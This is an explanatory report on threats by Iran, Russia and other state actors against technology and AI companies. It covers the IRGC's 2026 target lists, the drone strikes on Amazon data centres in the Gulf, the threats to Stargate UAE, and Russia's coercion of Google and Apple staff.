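# Threats by states and armed groups against AI and technology companies, and how AI labs respond

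## What these threats are and why AI companies are exposed to them

On 31 March 2026, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of the country's armed forces, named 18 companies, most of them American technology firms, and threatened to strike one of their facilities for every further assassination in Iran. It told the companies' employees to leave their workplaces and people living within a kilometre of those sites to evacuate, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026).

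The war between Iran and the United States and Israel was then a month old. It had begun with the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials had died since. The IRGC held technology companies partly responsible. It said American computing and AI firms were "the main element in the design and tracking of assassination targets", according to the translation in w.media's *Iran threatens US tech companies, Trump says war objectives "nearing completion"*. The list included Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and the data-analysis firm Palantir, as well as a bank, an aircraft manufacturer and two firms based in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). OpenAI and Anthropic were not on it, though Google owns their main rival, Google DeepMind.

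A named target is a company that a state actor or armed group has publicly said it may attack. A state actor is a government, its armed forces or intelligence services, or a group acting on its behalf. An armed group is any organised force that is not a state's own military, whether or not a state backs it. The IRGC also called the 18 companies "legitimate targets". Under the law of war, whether a particular building is a lawful target depends on what it contributes to military action, not on that label.

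### Three kinds of state pressure

A state actor makes an open threat of armed attack so that the company, its staff and the governments behind them will hear it. The threatened harm is physical, such as a missile or drone hitting an office or a data centre. Such threats often come with a condition and a time. The IRGC threatened to target US tech firms if there were further assassinations, starting at 8 pm in Tehran (16:30 GMT) on 1 April with no end date, according to Business Recorder's *Iran Guards say will target US tech firms if more leaders killed* (2026). Some threats cover companies without naming them. Naharnet's *Tehran threatens regional infrastructure if US attacks Iran's* (2026) reported a July warning from the spokesman for Iran's military headquarters that if the United States attacked Iran's infrastructure, "all infrastructure in the region" would be "crushed under the steel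 blows" of Iranian forces, which, taken literally, includes every data centre in the Gulf.

A government can intimidate or coerce a company's staff without using military force. It can call an employee in for questioning, hold on to their passport, pressure relatives who still live in the country, or send someone to follow them abroad. Usually it wants the company to do something, such as remove a post, hand over a user's data or drop a project. It picks an employee it can reach, who may be quite junior and have no say in the decision. The IRGC's advice to staff "to immediately leave their workplaces to preserve their lives" is partly intimidation too. It reads as a warning to spare civilians, but it could also empty an office without an attack.

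Covert theft and sabotage work only while the company doesn't notice them. An intelligence service may break into a network from outside, or it may recruit, coerce or plant someone with authorised access. Harm by anyone with such access is called an insider threat, and insiders can also act alone. At an AI lab, the main target is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards.

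These kinds of pressure can occur together. On 12 March, during a month of Iranian missile and drone attacks on the country, Bahrain announced the arrest of four of its citizens on suspicion of passing sensitive information to the IRGC. Such spying may well help an attacker choose targets. After the April ceasefire, a hacker group with ties to Iran publicly said it would pause its attacks on the United States, although such operations are normally covert.

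Violence by private individuals is a different problem from attacks by states and armed groups, even when the victim is the same. A person with a grievance against an AI company has to get close to a building or a home, and is limited to weapons one person can carry. Guards, locked lobbies and police investigations are reasonable defences against that, but they can't stop a drone launched from hundreds of kilometres away. Shooting it down takes air defences, which governments operate. Likewise, moving computing work out of the Gulf does not protect an executive whose home address is on the internet. A company's security posture consists of all its measures to protect people, buildings, computers and information, together with the threats those measures are designed to handle. When a company hires more guards in the same month that a state threatens it, the timing alone does not show which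 threat prompted the hiring.

### What the companies do, and where they have buildings

An AI lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Training is a very large computation that runs for weeks or months and adjusts the model's weights until its answers are useful. Labs have offices in several countries, so they have staff abroad to protect. But independent labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented their computers from other companies, so a strike on the computers they use would usually hit another company's building. Google is the main exception, since it trains models, runs a cloud business and designs chips.

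That other company is typically a cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google or Oracle. Cloud providers fill warehouse-sized data centres with computers and rent them out. They build in many countries because distance slows a service down, and because some governments and banks insist on keeping their data in their own country. They therefore have the most sites that could be attacked. bne IntelliNews noted that several of the 18 companies have offices and data centres in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

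Chip makers supply the processors inside those data centres. Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies, mainly the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, to make them, while Intel also runs its own factories. A strike on an Nvidia sales office in the Gulf could kill people, but it would barely affect the world's chip supply.

The IRGC did not draw these distinctions. TechRepublic's *Iran Threatens to Attack Apple, Google, and Other US Tech Firms* sorted the 18 companies on the list by type of business and put six under infrastructure and cloud, the largest group. Two of those six, Dell and HP, mainly sell hardware. The list left out Amazon, the largest cloud provider, although its data centres in the UAE and Bahrain had been damaged at the start of March.

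A cloud region is a group of data centres that a provider runs in one area, such as the UAE. Each region is divided into several availability zones, which consist of one or more data centres and have their own power and cooling so that one zone can fail without the others. A customer who keeps copies of a service in two zones can lose one and continue operating. This design protects against fires, floods and power cuts, which seldom strike two zones together, but an enemy can deliberately target both. On 1 March objects struck a data centre in one zone of Amazon's UAE region and started a fire, and a second zone had power problems later the same day.

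To serve customers from a region, an AI provider loads a copy of the model's weights onto machines there. Destroying those machines interrupts the service and costs a great deal of money, but the lab has other copies and can run the model elsewhere. If someone steals a single copy of the weights, however, they have the entire model, and the lab cannot take it back. A data centre abroad can therefore be exposed to both air attack and covert copying, which require largely different defences.

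A company with an office in a war zone is also at risk of being hit by accident, even if the IRGC isn't targeting it. The UAE says its air defences had shot down 551 ballistic missiles, 2,265 drones and 29 cruise missiles by 10 May. Debris from these interceptions fell on Abu Dhabi and Dubai, damaging buildings and starting fires.

### How a model reaches a military user

A military can use a lab's model without dealing with the lab directly. The lab licenses the model to a cloud provider, whose customers send text to the model over a network and get answers back without holding the weights. A defence ministry or intelligence agency that already rents computers from that provider can then use the model there, sometimes in data centres the provider reserves for secret work.

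Officers often use an AI lab's model through a contractor's software. The contractor might build a tool for sorting intelligence reports, for example, and use the model to read and summarise them. The officer may not know whose model the tool uses, and the lab may see very little of what the officer asks. Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon set up an arrangement of this type for American defence and intelligence agencies in November 2024.

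"State work" here means the products and services a company supplies to a government, chiefly to its military and intelligence services. Iran's accusation rests on this work, and for some of the 18 companies the link is plausible. bne IntelliNews wrote that Palantir "has been widely reported" to supply targeting and battlefield analysis in the war. The link is much harder to see for Tesla or JP Morgan. Outsiders can rarely tell which model, cloud or contractor had a part in a particular strike, and the IRGC responded by blaming the whole industry.

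The same goes for the Gulf's own AI industry. One of the two UAE companies on the list was G42, an AI firm in Abu Dhabi, and bne IntelliNews took its inclusion as a sign that Tehran thinks the UAE shares intelligence with the United States and Israel. Military ties over AI later became more visible on 28 July, when CENTCOM, the American military command for the Middle East, announced in its *Public Releases* a joint AI task force with the UAE, the command's first with a single partner country.

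### The war in outline

The war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli forces carried out nearly 900 air strikes and killed Khamenei and dozens of officials. Iran answered with missiles and drones against Israel, American bases and the Gulf states, and blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow way out of the Persian Gulf. A two-week ceasefire began on 8 April (7 April in Washington), and President Trump extended it on 21 April. The two sides exchanged fire in early June, signed a memorandum on 17 June that gave them 60 days to negotiate, and were fighting again in the second week of July. On 2 August Trump said he had called off a planned assault. The memorandum expired on 17 August with no final deal, according to The Indian Express' *The Iran-US MoU ends today* (2026). Direct fighting slowed in the autumn while an American naval blockade of Iranian ports continued,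 and on 9 November Trump called the war "militarily, effectively over", according to the timeline in Goel's *Trump says Iran war is 'effectively over'* (2026). In December the two countries were still trading strikes, though less often, and mediation had stalled, according to Los Angeles Times' *Iran says war with U.S. remains volatile* (2026). An American F-16 was lost near the strait on 4 December, and the next day Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, described the situation as "no war and no peace", in Gulf News' *'All negotiations with the US have ended up with war'*.

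Journalists disagreed about whether the US-Iran ceasefire had ended in July. *Iran war* (Burke and Tamsut, 2026) reported that Trump declared it "over" on 8 July, after a night of American strikes in response to Iranian attacks on ships. On 9 July, ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) still described a truce on the edge of collapse, although American forces had by then struck on a second night and hit 90 targets. On 14 July, *US attacks Iran and Tehran retaliates across the Middle East* (Gambrell, 2026) described a threatened return to all-out war. On 16 July, Naharnet reported that the war was resuming.

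Most of this is a disagreement about words, and the choice of label made little practical difference to a company with people in Dubai. The strikes continued, and CENTCOM announced the end of a 13th night of them on 23 July, then further strikes on 29 July and 1 September. It seems safe to say that the ceasefire ended on 7–8 July and that heavy fighting followed, though not a second campaign on the scale of March. *Iran Update Special Report, August 10, 2026* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, refers to the "Spring 2026" war as a separate episode.

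### Who speaks for Iran

Threats against companies have come from several Iranian bodies, and they do not all carry the same weight. The armed forces have three main branches under the supreme leader: the IRGC, the regular military (the Artesh) and the Law Enforcement Command. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Explainer Iranian Armed Forces*, two other bodies coordinate these branches. The General Staff handles strategy and military policy, and the Khatam al-Anbiya Central Headquarters plans and coordinates joint operations. The Central Headquarters was presumably the "military headquarters" behind the July threat to the region's infrastructure. The IRGC also controls an engineering firm called Khatam al-Anbiya, so the two are easy to confuse in headlines.

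The two coordinating bodies are being merged. On 10 August the new supreme leader, Khamenei's son Mojtaba, told the chief of the General Staff, Major General Ali Abdollahi, to "complete the process", the Institute for the Study of War reported. Kurdistan 24's *Iranian Military Commander Meets Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei* also names Abdollahi as commander of the headquarters. An organisation chart is only a rough guide, because informal networks and personal relationships matter about as much as formal rank, according to the Institute for the Study of War, and Ali Khamenei sometimes gave orders directly to the heads of the branches.

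Tasnim, the news agency that carried the 31 March statement, is semi-official. Belshaw's blog post *US Big Tech infrastructure as "legitimate targets"*, which draws on Al Jazeera, describes it as linked to the IRGC. Tasnim has also published a list of American companies' offices and infrastructure in the region. When the IRGC issues a statement through Tasnim, it commits itself publicly. A list that Tasnim publishes under its own name is weaker evidence of what the armed forces intend, but the agency's ties to the IRGC still make it worth taking seriously.

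Civilian officials give another account. The Los Angeles Times reported that Araghchi repeated on 5 December that Iran aims at American military bases and not at neighbouring countries, adding that "sometimes maybe one rocket goes out of hand". His account is hard to reconcile with the IRGC's statement of 31 March, which threatened commercial property and named its owners.

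## Iran's target lists and the strikes on data centres in 2026

Iran hit commercial data centres before any Iranian body had published a target list of technology companies. On 1 March, the second day of the war, part of the UAE region of Amazon Web Services (AWS) lost power at 4:51 pm local time. AWS at first attributed the outage to "a localized power issue", according to Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), a notice from the networking company to its customers. AWS then said "objects" had struck its infrastructure, and The Stack reported that two of the region's zones were down.

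AWS first said publicly that the objects were drones about 35 hours after the outage began. "In the UAE, two of our facilities were directly struck," it wrote on its status page, as quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026). A drone strike near a third facility, in Bahrain, also caused damage there. AWS expected the recovery "to be prolonged given the nature of the physical damage involved", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

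Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, reported for the Associated Press that the drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water from firefighting caused further damage. AWS advised customers to move their work out of both countries. Banks, ride-hailing apps and payment services across the Gulf had trouble for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Hardly anyone outside the region would have noticed. Chan contrasted the attack with earlier AWS failures, in which faulty software had knocked out services around the world.

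Iran very probably meant to hit the two UAE sites. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, called this "highly likely" because Iran had been striking other Gulf targets fairly precisely and its drones can easily hit something as large as a data centre. The IRGC also claimed the attacks. It told state media that they were meant to identify the centres' role in the enemy's military and intelligence work (Desmarais, 2026, *‘Enemy technology infrastructure’*).

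Iran's intended target in Bahrain is less clear. The Stack dated the outage there to Monday 2 March, a day after the first one in the UAE. AWS described a drone strike nearby, while Desmarais wrote that debris from another attack site had fallen on the building. Iran may have aimed at the data centre and missed, or aimed at something else.

### Tasnim's list of 11 March

Ten days later Tasnim published a list titled "Iran's New Targets", according to Adnkronos' *From Amazon to Microsoft, US Big Tech in Tehran’s crosshairs* (2026). The list named seven companies: Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. Tasnim also identified particular sites. All Israel News counted 29 offices, data centres and research hubs in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE, and Desmarais put the number at roughly 30.

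Several of the sites were in Tel Aviv, including Palantir's main offices there, Nvidia's engineering centre, and offices of Amazon and Microsoft. Tasnim picked most locations because they develop AI or coordinate cloud services for the Middle East, Desmarais reported. Tasnim accused four offices of Oracle, IBM and Google, in Jerusalem, Tel Aviv and Abu Dhabi, of providing infrastructure for "military entities". The accusation had some basis in Google's case, because Google and Amazon have held a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus since 2021 to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing.

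The list came out on the day Iranian officials were protesting about an Israeli attack on a bank branch in Tehran. A spokesman for the Khatam al-Anbiya headquarters said "the enemy left our hands open to targeting economic centres and banks", as quoted in The New Republic's *Iran to Target Tech Companies Like Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Tasnim similarly argued that Iran had more legitimate targets than before because the conflict was turning into an "infrastructure war".

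Accounts differ on whose list this was. RUSI said the IRGC defined the targets. All Israel News attributed the declaration to the IRGC and Tasnim together, while Adnkronos and Desmarais attributed it to Tasnim alone. On 16 March the IRGC itself told employees of American companies to leave their sites, adding that "these areas will soon be targeted". It did not make clear which companies it meant, according to L'Orient Today's *Iran Guards threaten to target US companies in region, urge evacuations* (2026).

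American officials had already warned managers with staff in Israel about their offices there at the start of the war, according to Calcalist's *Iran targets American tech centers in Israel*. The newspaper also noted that Tasnim's list did not include Apple, which has development sites in Israel, though Apple was on the next list.

### The IRGC's list of 31 March

At the end of the month the IRGC published its own list of 18 companies. In alphabetical order, they were:

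- Apple
- Boeing
- Cisco
- Dell
- G42
- General Electric
- Google
- HP
- IBM
- Intel
- JP Morgan
- Meta
- Microsoft
- Nvidia
- Oracle
- Palantir
- Spire Solutions
- Tesla

The IRGC's list included six of the seven companies Tasnim had named, leaving out Amazon. Unlike Tasnim, the IRGC gave no addresses, so readers could not tell which of Microsoft's or Cisco's offices in the region it meant.

Some reports add Amazon to the IRGC's list. The Next Web (2026) wrote of 18 companies but named 19, including Amazon. bne IntelliNews, Quartz and *Iran threatens ‘destruction’ of 18 major US companies* (McLaughlin, 2026) all give the same 18 names, without Amazon. Journalists most likely merged the IRGC's list with Tasnim's, which includes Amazon. Capacity (2026), for example, reported Tasnim's list and then added the IRGC's statement to the same article as an update.

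OpenAI and Anthropic were on neither list. Anthropic's absence is a little surprising, since the IRGC was accusing American AI companies of helping to choose whom to kill, and Engadget's *Iran threatens imminent attacks on US tech companies in the Middle East* noted reports that the United States had used Anthropic's AI in its first air strikes of the war.

Counts of the American companies vary too, but the list probably had 16 American companies and two from the UAE. Capacity counted G42, the Abu Dhabi AI firm, as the only company from outside the United States. Commersant's *Iran says it will attack 17 American tech companies in Middle East* reached the same result by counting "Spire Solution" as American. Newsquawk's *IRGC announces that it in response to terrorist operations* printed the stock-market symbol of Spire Global, an American satellite operator, next to that entry. But Quartz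 and McLaughlin both took the IRGC to mean Spire Solutions, a cybersecurity firm in Dubai, whose name is a much closer match.

The terms of the threat differ somewhat between translations. In Quartz's version, the IRGC promised that "for every assassination, an American company will be destroyed". McLaughlin quotes Tasnim's English text, in which the companies would lose "their respective units" for "each terror act in Iran". Destroying a unit, such as one office, would do much less damage than destroying a company, but "terror act" could cover more than the killing of a leader. Quartz, citing *Time*, also reported that the IRGC blamed the companies for the deaths of Khamenei and the IRGC's commander-in-chief, Mohammad Pakpour.

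In all versions, the threat would take effect at 8 pm Tehran time on Wednesday 1 April. The warning to people living within a kilometre applied "across all countries in the region", according to The Statesman's *Iran warns it will attack US firms in region on April 1*. A circle of that radius covers about three square kilometres. It would include hotels, homes and many other employers around an office tower in central Dubai or Manama, Bahrain's capital. The IRGC did not say how long people should stay away.

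At least one government passed the warning on to its citizens. The Embassy of Japan in Bahrain's notice, *米国関連企業への脅威情報(４月１日）*, gave the deadline as 7:30 pm Bahrain time and named the districts where the companies were said to have offices, northern Manama and Seef. The embassy asked Japanese citizens to avoid unnecessary visits to those buildings and neighbouring ones for the time being. It understood the trigger more broadly than most newspapers did, warning that any attack on Iran after the deadline could lead to an attack on one of the companies.

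Intel said it was taking steps to protect its workers and facilities in the Middle East. Microsoft, Google and JP Morgan did not give Quartz a statement.

### The April attacks in Bahrain and Dubai

Iran struck before its own deadline. On 1 April, civil defence teams in Bahrain were putting out a fire at a company's facility "as a result of Iranian aggression", according to the interior ministry, which did not name the company (Gujarat Samachar, *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*, 2026). A person familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that the attack had damaged Amazon's cloud operations (cited in Pattanaik, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, 2026). Deccan Herald's *Amazon's cloud business in Bahrain damaged in Iran strike* (2026) was time-stamped at the equivalent of 1:47 pm in Tehran, about six hours before the threat was due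 to take effect.

The building may have been Batelco's rather than Amazon's. Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center* (2026) reports that Iranian missiles struck the headquarters of Batelco, a Bahraini telecoms company, at Hamala, and describes the site as an important one for AWS equipment. This is compatible with the *Financial Times* report, because cloud providers sometimes rent space in other companies' buildings. If Al Bawaba is right, Iran struck Batelco, which was on neither of the March lists, because it housed Amazon's equipment.

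On 2 April the IRGC said, "We struck the data centres of two American companies," meaning Amazon's in Bahrain and Oracle's in Dubai, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). It referred to its earlier warnings and said that it wanted to disable "the terror machine". In a statement earlier that day, the IRGC had said it destroyed Amazon's centre and called this its first action against American and Israeli "espionage" firms in the region, according to a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua in The Star, *Iran says attacks Oracle data center; Dubai authorities deny* (2026). The claim that this was the first such action is hard to reconcile with the IRGC's claims in March that it had attacked Amazon.

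Channels TV's *Iran Claims Strikes On UAE, Bahrain, Israel* (2026) reports that Iran's military headquarters, Khatam al-Anbiya, gave a different reason for that day's attacks on the three countries, calling them a response to strikes on Iran's steel industry. It also reports that Tasnim quoted the IRGC's navy on the two data centres. The data centre strikes may have been part of the same wave or a separate operation. Either way, a company trying to work out what had prompted the attack would have found two different explanations.

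There is good evidence of serious damage in Bahrain, where the whole cloud region was in effect offline for the software company Kong and the database company MongoDB. Kong, which runs part of its service on AWS, reported the loss of several zones on 2 April and could not tell customers when service would be restored (*Major outage in Konnect Middle East region*, 2026). Some of this trouble was older, as Kong had already been operating in Bahrain with fewer zones than usual and had reported rising error rates on 23 March. MongoDB told customers in *Impaired Cluster Operations* that their Bahrain workloads were "currently not operational" and that they could not move them to another region.

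AWS said on 30 April that its UAE and Bahrain regions had both "suffered damage as a result of the conflict in the Middle East" and still could not support customers' applications, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). This wording could refer to damage in March, April or both. The case for a second hit on Amazon therefore rests on the ministry's statement, the *Financial Times*' source, the IRGC's claim and the timing of the outage, which together are fairly convincing.

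AWS eventually told customers that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones. In mid-September, its damaged facilities in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were "still mostly offline", with no date for completing repairs, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026).

The Oracle claim is much weaker. Dubai's media office rejected it as false on 3 April. w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* reports that a day later the office said debris from an aerial interception had fallen on the facade of the Oracle building in Dubai Internet City, a business district, and that nobody was hurt. Dubai had reason to play the incident down, and the IRGC had reason to exaggerate it. Dubai's two statements do not necessarily contradict each other, since debris falling on the outside of an office is not a strike on a data centre.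 An Iranian drone or missile may well have been heading that way, though.

### The Stargate video

The next threat was against Stargate UAE, an AI campus under construction in Abu Dhabi. On 3 April Ebrahim Zolfaghari, an IRGC brigadier general, published a video with satellite images of the site, according to Small Wars Journal, which put the cost of the campus at $30 billion. The on-screen text read "Nothing stays hidden from our sight, though hidden by Google", w.media reported. This was presumably a jibe about how little of the site Google's maps show. The video ended with a promise to do "whatever it takes" to defend Iran.

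Three days before the video, the IRGC had tied its threat against the listed technology companies to the killing of Iranian leaders. Zolfaghari instead tied a strike on the Stargate AI campus to Trump's threat of 30 March to bomb Iranian power stations and desalination plants if Iran did not agree to a deal soon.

OpenAI's link to Stargate UAE was looser than news reports suggest when they call it OpenAI's campus, as they often do. The New Republic described a 10-square-mile site involving Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco, all of which were on the IRGC's list. The Emiratis planned a complex that would draw 5 gigawatts of power, and American and Emirati officials said that OpenAI would be the first tenant and would eventually take a fifth of the capacity. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had still not signed a lease by mid-September, and the deal appeared to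 have stalled. The newspaper reported that the attacks had made the Gulf a riskier place to invest, but it did not establish that they caused the delay.

There is no known Iranian strike on the campus. The ceasefire began on 8 April, five days after the video.

### Threats and outcomes in March and April

The table covers only the Gulf states. Many of the sites on Tasnim's list were in Israel, which Iran was also attacking, and damage to company offices there would need a separate count.

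| Date | Site | On a list beforehand? | What Iran claimed | What the company or host state confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Two AWS data centres in the UAE | No, neither list existed yet | The IRGC claimed the attacks through state media | AWS: drones "directly struck" both |
| 1–2 March | One AWS data centre in Bahrain | No, neither list existed yet | The IRGC claimed the attacks on AWS as a group | AWS: a drone strike close by caused damage |
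| 1 April | A company's site in Bahrain, reportedly Batelco's headquarters with AWS equipment inside | Amazon on Tasnim's list only, Batelco on neither | The IRGC said that it had destroyed Amazon's cloud centre | Interior ministry: a fire after an Iranian attack, no company named. AWS: war damage to its Bahrain region, in general terms |
| 2 April (date of claim) | Oracle in Dubai | Yes, on both lists | The IRGC said that it had struck Oracle's data centre | Dubai: no strike on a data centre, later interception debris on the facade of Oracle's building |
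| 3 April (date of threat) | Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi | OpenAI on neither list. Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco on the IRGC's | No known claim of a strike | No known damage |
| From 1 April | Gulf sites of the other 17 companies on the IRGC's list | Yes | No known claim of a strike | No known damage |

The IRGC's list was a poor guide to what Iran would hit. Amazon, which was not on it, suffered all the known serious damage. The only confirmed harm in the Gulf to any of the 18 listed companies was debris on the front of a building. It would have been more accurate to ignore the lists and assume that Iran would return to a company it had already attacked. But the sample is tiny, and the ceasefire came a week after the deadline, so nobody can know how many of the listed companies the IRGC would have attacked if the fighting had continued.

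### Threats after the ceasefire

After April, Iran's threats extended beyond data centres to undersea cables. In May Iran suggested that it would charge the largest technology companies for using the cables that pass through the Strait of Hormuz, and state-linked media threatened to disrupt the traffic if the companies did not pay. In November shipping sources reported several Iranian vessels at anchor near a cable route in the Gulf. Both episodes appear in EuroZprávy.cz's *Uvrhneme americkou ekonomiku do nové hospodářské krize, varuje Írán*, which relays a CNN analysis. Six cable systems run through the strait and carry less than 1 percent of the world's international capacity, so cutting them would do far more harm to the Gulf states than to the companies' customers elsewhere.

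The July warning about "all infrastructure in the region" did not mention data centres, but the senior Iranian official Mohsen Rezaei explicitly mentioned them again in an interview that CNN published on 29 November. Rezaei had become secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, which coordinates the country's security policy, in August. TASS's *Iran to strike regional AI data centers if US resumes war* describes the interview as his first with a Western outlet since his appointment.

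Rezaei said that if Trump restarted the war, Iran would target the data centres that American companies were building in the region to serve AI. In his view, these sites had put "the heart of the US economy" within Iran's reach. He predicted "the greatest economic crisis of the century", worse than the one that began in 1929, and a "massive collapse" of the American capital market. According to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*, he said the damage would reach the savings and investments of every American family. He did not identify any site or say that anyone had ordered an attack.

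He also said that Iran had prepared to break the American naval blockade. When asked about a letter from Vice President JD Vance, he wondered whether answering it would achieve anything, since Trump had disregarded the June agreement after Vance signed it. The threat to data centres was part of a longer complaint about the war, which had not ended even though full-scale fighting had stopped.

Reports differ on what would trigger an attack. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reported that Rezaei had threatened to act if the White House ordered new military strikes, while other outlets wrote that he meant a resumption of the war. The second reading makes more sense, because American forces had kept striking Iranian targets from time to time that autumn, which would already have met the first condition.

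Rezaei also threatened a new kind of target, data centres still under construction. The March attacks interrupted services that people were using. A strike on an unfinished data centre would cut off no customers, but it would destroy expensive buildings and equipment and might frighten investors, which Rezaei said was his aim. The same is true of a strike on Stargate, but Zolfaghari had threatened one campus, while Rezaei threatened unfinished data centres as a category.

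About half a dozen analysts whom CNN consulted for a follow-up on 1 December did not believe the economic forecast. They said that large, sustained attacks could seriously harm the Gulf economies but would not paralyse global networks or bring down the American economy, according to Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*. Verineia Codrean of the consultancy EUROATLAS thought serious disruption in the Gulf was plausible, but said the claim about a collapse of the American market went beyond the evidence. Jonathan Hjembo of the telecoms research firm TeleGeography pointed out that data centres connect to one another locally, regionally and globally, so losing any single point would not bring the internet down.

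Any new attack would have many possible targets. The six states of the Gulf Cooperation Council have about 115 data centres, most of them in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, according to figures from the market research firm Arizton cited by CNN. Saudi Arabia plans to build the most new data centre capacity, about 3.8 gigawatts. As of early December, there were no known new attacks on data centres in these states.

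## Other states and armed groups that have threatened technology firms

Russia published a target list on 15 April 2026, five weeks after the Iranian news agency Tasnim published one. It listed the addresses of companies that, according to Russia's defence ministry, made drones or drone parts for Ukraine. Russia had already been pressuring technology companies for years, at first through their employees in Moscow.

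### Threats to staff in Moscow

In September 2021 Google and Apple removed an opposition app from their Russian app stores after officials threatened to jail their employees. Supporters of Alexei Navalny, an opposition leader then in prison, used the app for "smart voting", a scheme that recommended candidates, mostly Communists, who might defeat the ruling party. Russian courts had declared Navalny's organisations extremist and banned online references to smart voting, so the authorities accused the companies of defying the courts and meddling in a parliamentary election, according to Meyer (2021), in *Apple and Google’s removal of opposition voting app in Russia draws ire*.

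The pressure built over about a week. Bailiffs went to Google's Moscow office, though sources differ on why: Meyer says it was over the voting ban, and Good Morning America says it was over unpaid fines. On Thursday 16 September both companies had to appear before a committee of the upper house of parliament, where Senator Andrey Klimov threatened them with new legislation. The same day Vasily Piskarev, who headed a parliamentary committee on foreign interference, said the companies' staff could face criminal charges. The companies took the app down in Russia on Friday, the first of three days of voting, but users elsewhere could still see it.

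Russian agents had meanwhile gone to the home of Google's most senior executive in Moscow and told her to have the app removed within 24 hours or go to prison, *The Washington Post* reported in March 2022, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *How Putin's Pre-War Moves Against Google and Apple Prepared His Clampdown*. Google moved her to a hotel under an assumed name, hoping that other guests and the hotel's security staff would help protect her. The same agents came to her room and told her the deadline still stood. Within hours, the app was gone from both stores. Apple's main representative in Moscow had a similar experience.

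The main point is well supported, although some of the account rests on anonymous sources. Piskarev made his threat in public, and Meyer's source, a person close to Google, said on the day of the removal that the threat of imprisonment was the reason for it. Company officials thought the agents came from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, but neither company confirmed the story. Apple declined to comment and Google did not answer the newspaper's questions directly, according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia*.

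Russia also ordered 13 of the world's largest technology companies to keep staff in the country, where the authorities could arrest them for what their employers did. The *Post* reported that American executives called this the "hostage law".

Google's concession to Russia protected it for about six months. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a court froze the company's main Russian bank account, and bailiffs seized the money in it. Google said its Russian office could no longer pay employees or suppliers, according to Data Center Dynamics, though Russians could still use free services such as Search and YouTube. Most of the employees kept their jobs and left Russia, many for Dubai, according to OODA Loop. Dubai came under Iranian attack four years later.

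In 2024 and 2025 Apple removed at least 98 VPN apps from its Russian store, while Google resisted more than 200 demands from the Russian censor, Roskomnadzor, according to Platforma's *Big Tech and Russian Wartime Censorship*. VPNs (virtual private networks) get round national blocks by routing a user's connection through another computer, often in another country. One plausible explanation for the difference is that Google had by then moved its people out of Russia, whereas Apple still had employees there at least in March 2022, but other differences between the companies may matter as much.

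Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gave way at first. In 2024 it blocked several browser add-ons for users in Russia, including some designed to get round state censorship. Five days later it said it would restore them, even after considering "the potential risk to our community and staff", according to Human Rights Watch (2024).

Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram, has also publicly refused to comply. He faces criminal charges in Russia for "aiding terrorist activities". *Russia: Digital Iron Curtain Falls on Internet Freedom Protection Day* reports that he described the state's latest attempt to block Telegram as a way of forcing people onto "a state-controlled app built for surveillance and political censorship". Russia had banned Telegram before, under a 2016 law that required internet companies to hand over encryption keys, but it failed to make the block work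 and eventually lifted the ban. Roskomnadzor said that Durov had agreed to cooperate against terrorism and extremism, so even he has not refused all cooperation.

### Destructive hacking

A state can use hackers to damage a company that has no employees or buildings on its territory. In November 2014 hackers wiped computers at the film studio Sony Pictures and published its employees' emails. They wanted Sony to drop *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. In December they threatened cinemas that planned to show it, and the largest American chains backed out. Sony then cancelled the release. Two days later the FBI blamed North Korea, which denied involvement. Within about a week of cancelling, Sony released the film online and in a few hundred independent cinemas.

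Hackers attacked the American satellite company Viasat without making any demand. On 24 February 2022, around the time Russian troops crossed into Ukraine, they disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected customers to the company's KA-SAT satellite. They erased data that the modems needed to work, but left the satellite itself alone. Ukraine's armed forces used the network, as did households in several European countries and the operators of thousands of German wind turbines, who lost their remote connection to the turbines. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia in May 2022. Viasat shipped replacement modems and continued to operate the network.

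Sony could try to stop the pressure by giving the hackers what they wanted, but Viasat had no such choice because its attackers apparently aimed to cut off Ukrainian communications on the first day of the invasion. Destructive hacking continued in 2026, when Iranian hackers attacked Stryker, an American medical supply company, during Iran's war with the United States.

### Open threats before 2026

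Eight months after the Viasat attack, Russia openly threatened commercial satellites. Cyprus Mail (2022) reported that on 26 October 2022 Konstantin Vorontsov, deputy head of the Russian foreign ministry's arms control department, told a United Nations committee that "quasi-civilian infrastructure may be a legitimate target for a retaliatory strike". He called the use of Western satellites to help Ukraine "provocative" and "an extremely dangerous trend". The Moscow Times (2022) reported that he had given a similar warning in September.

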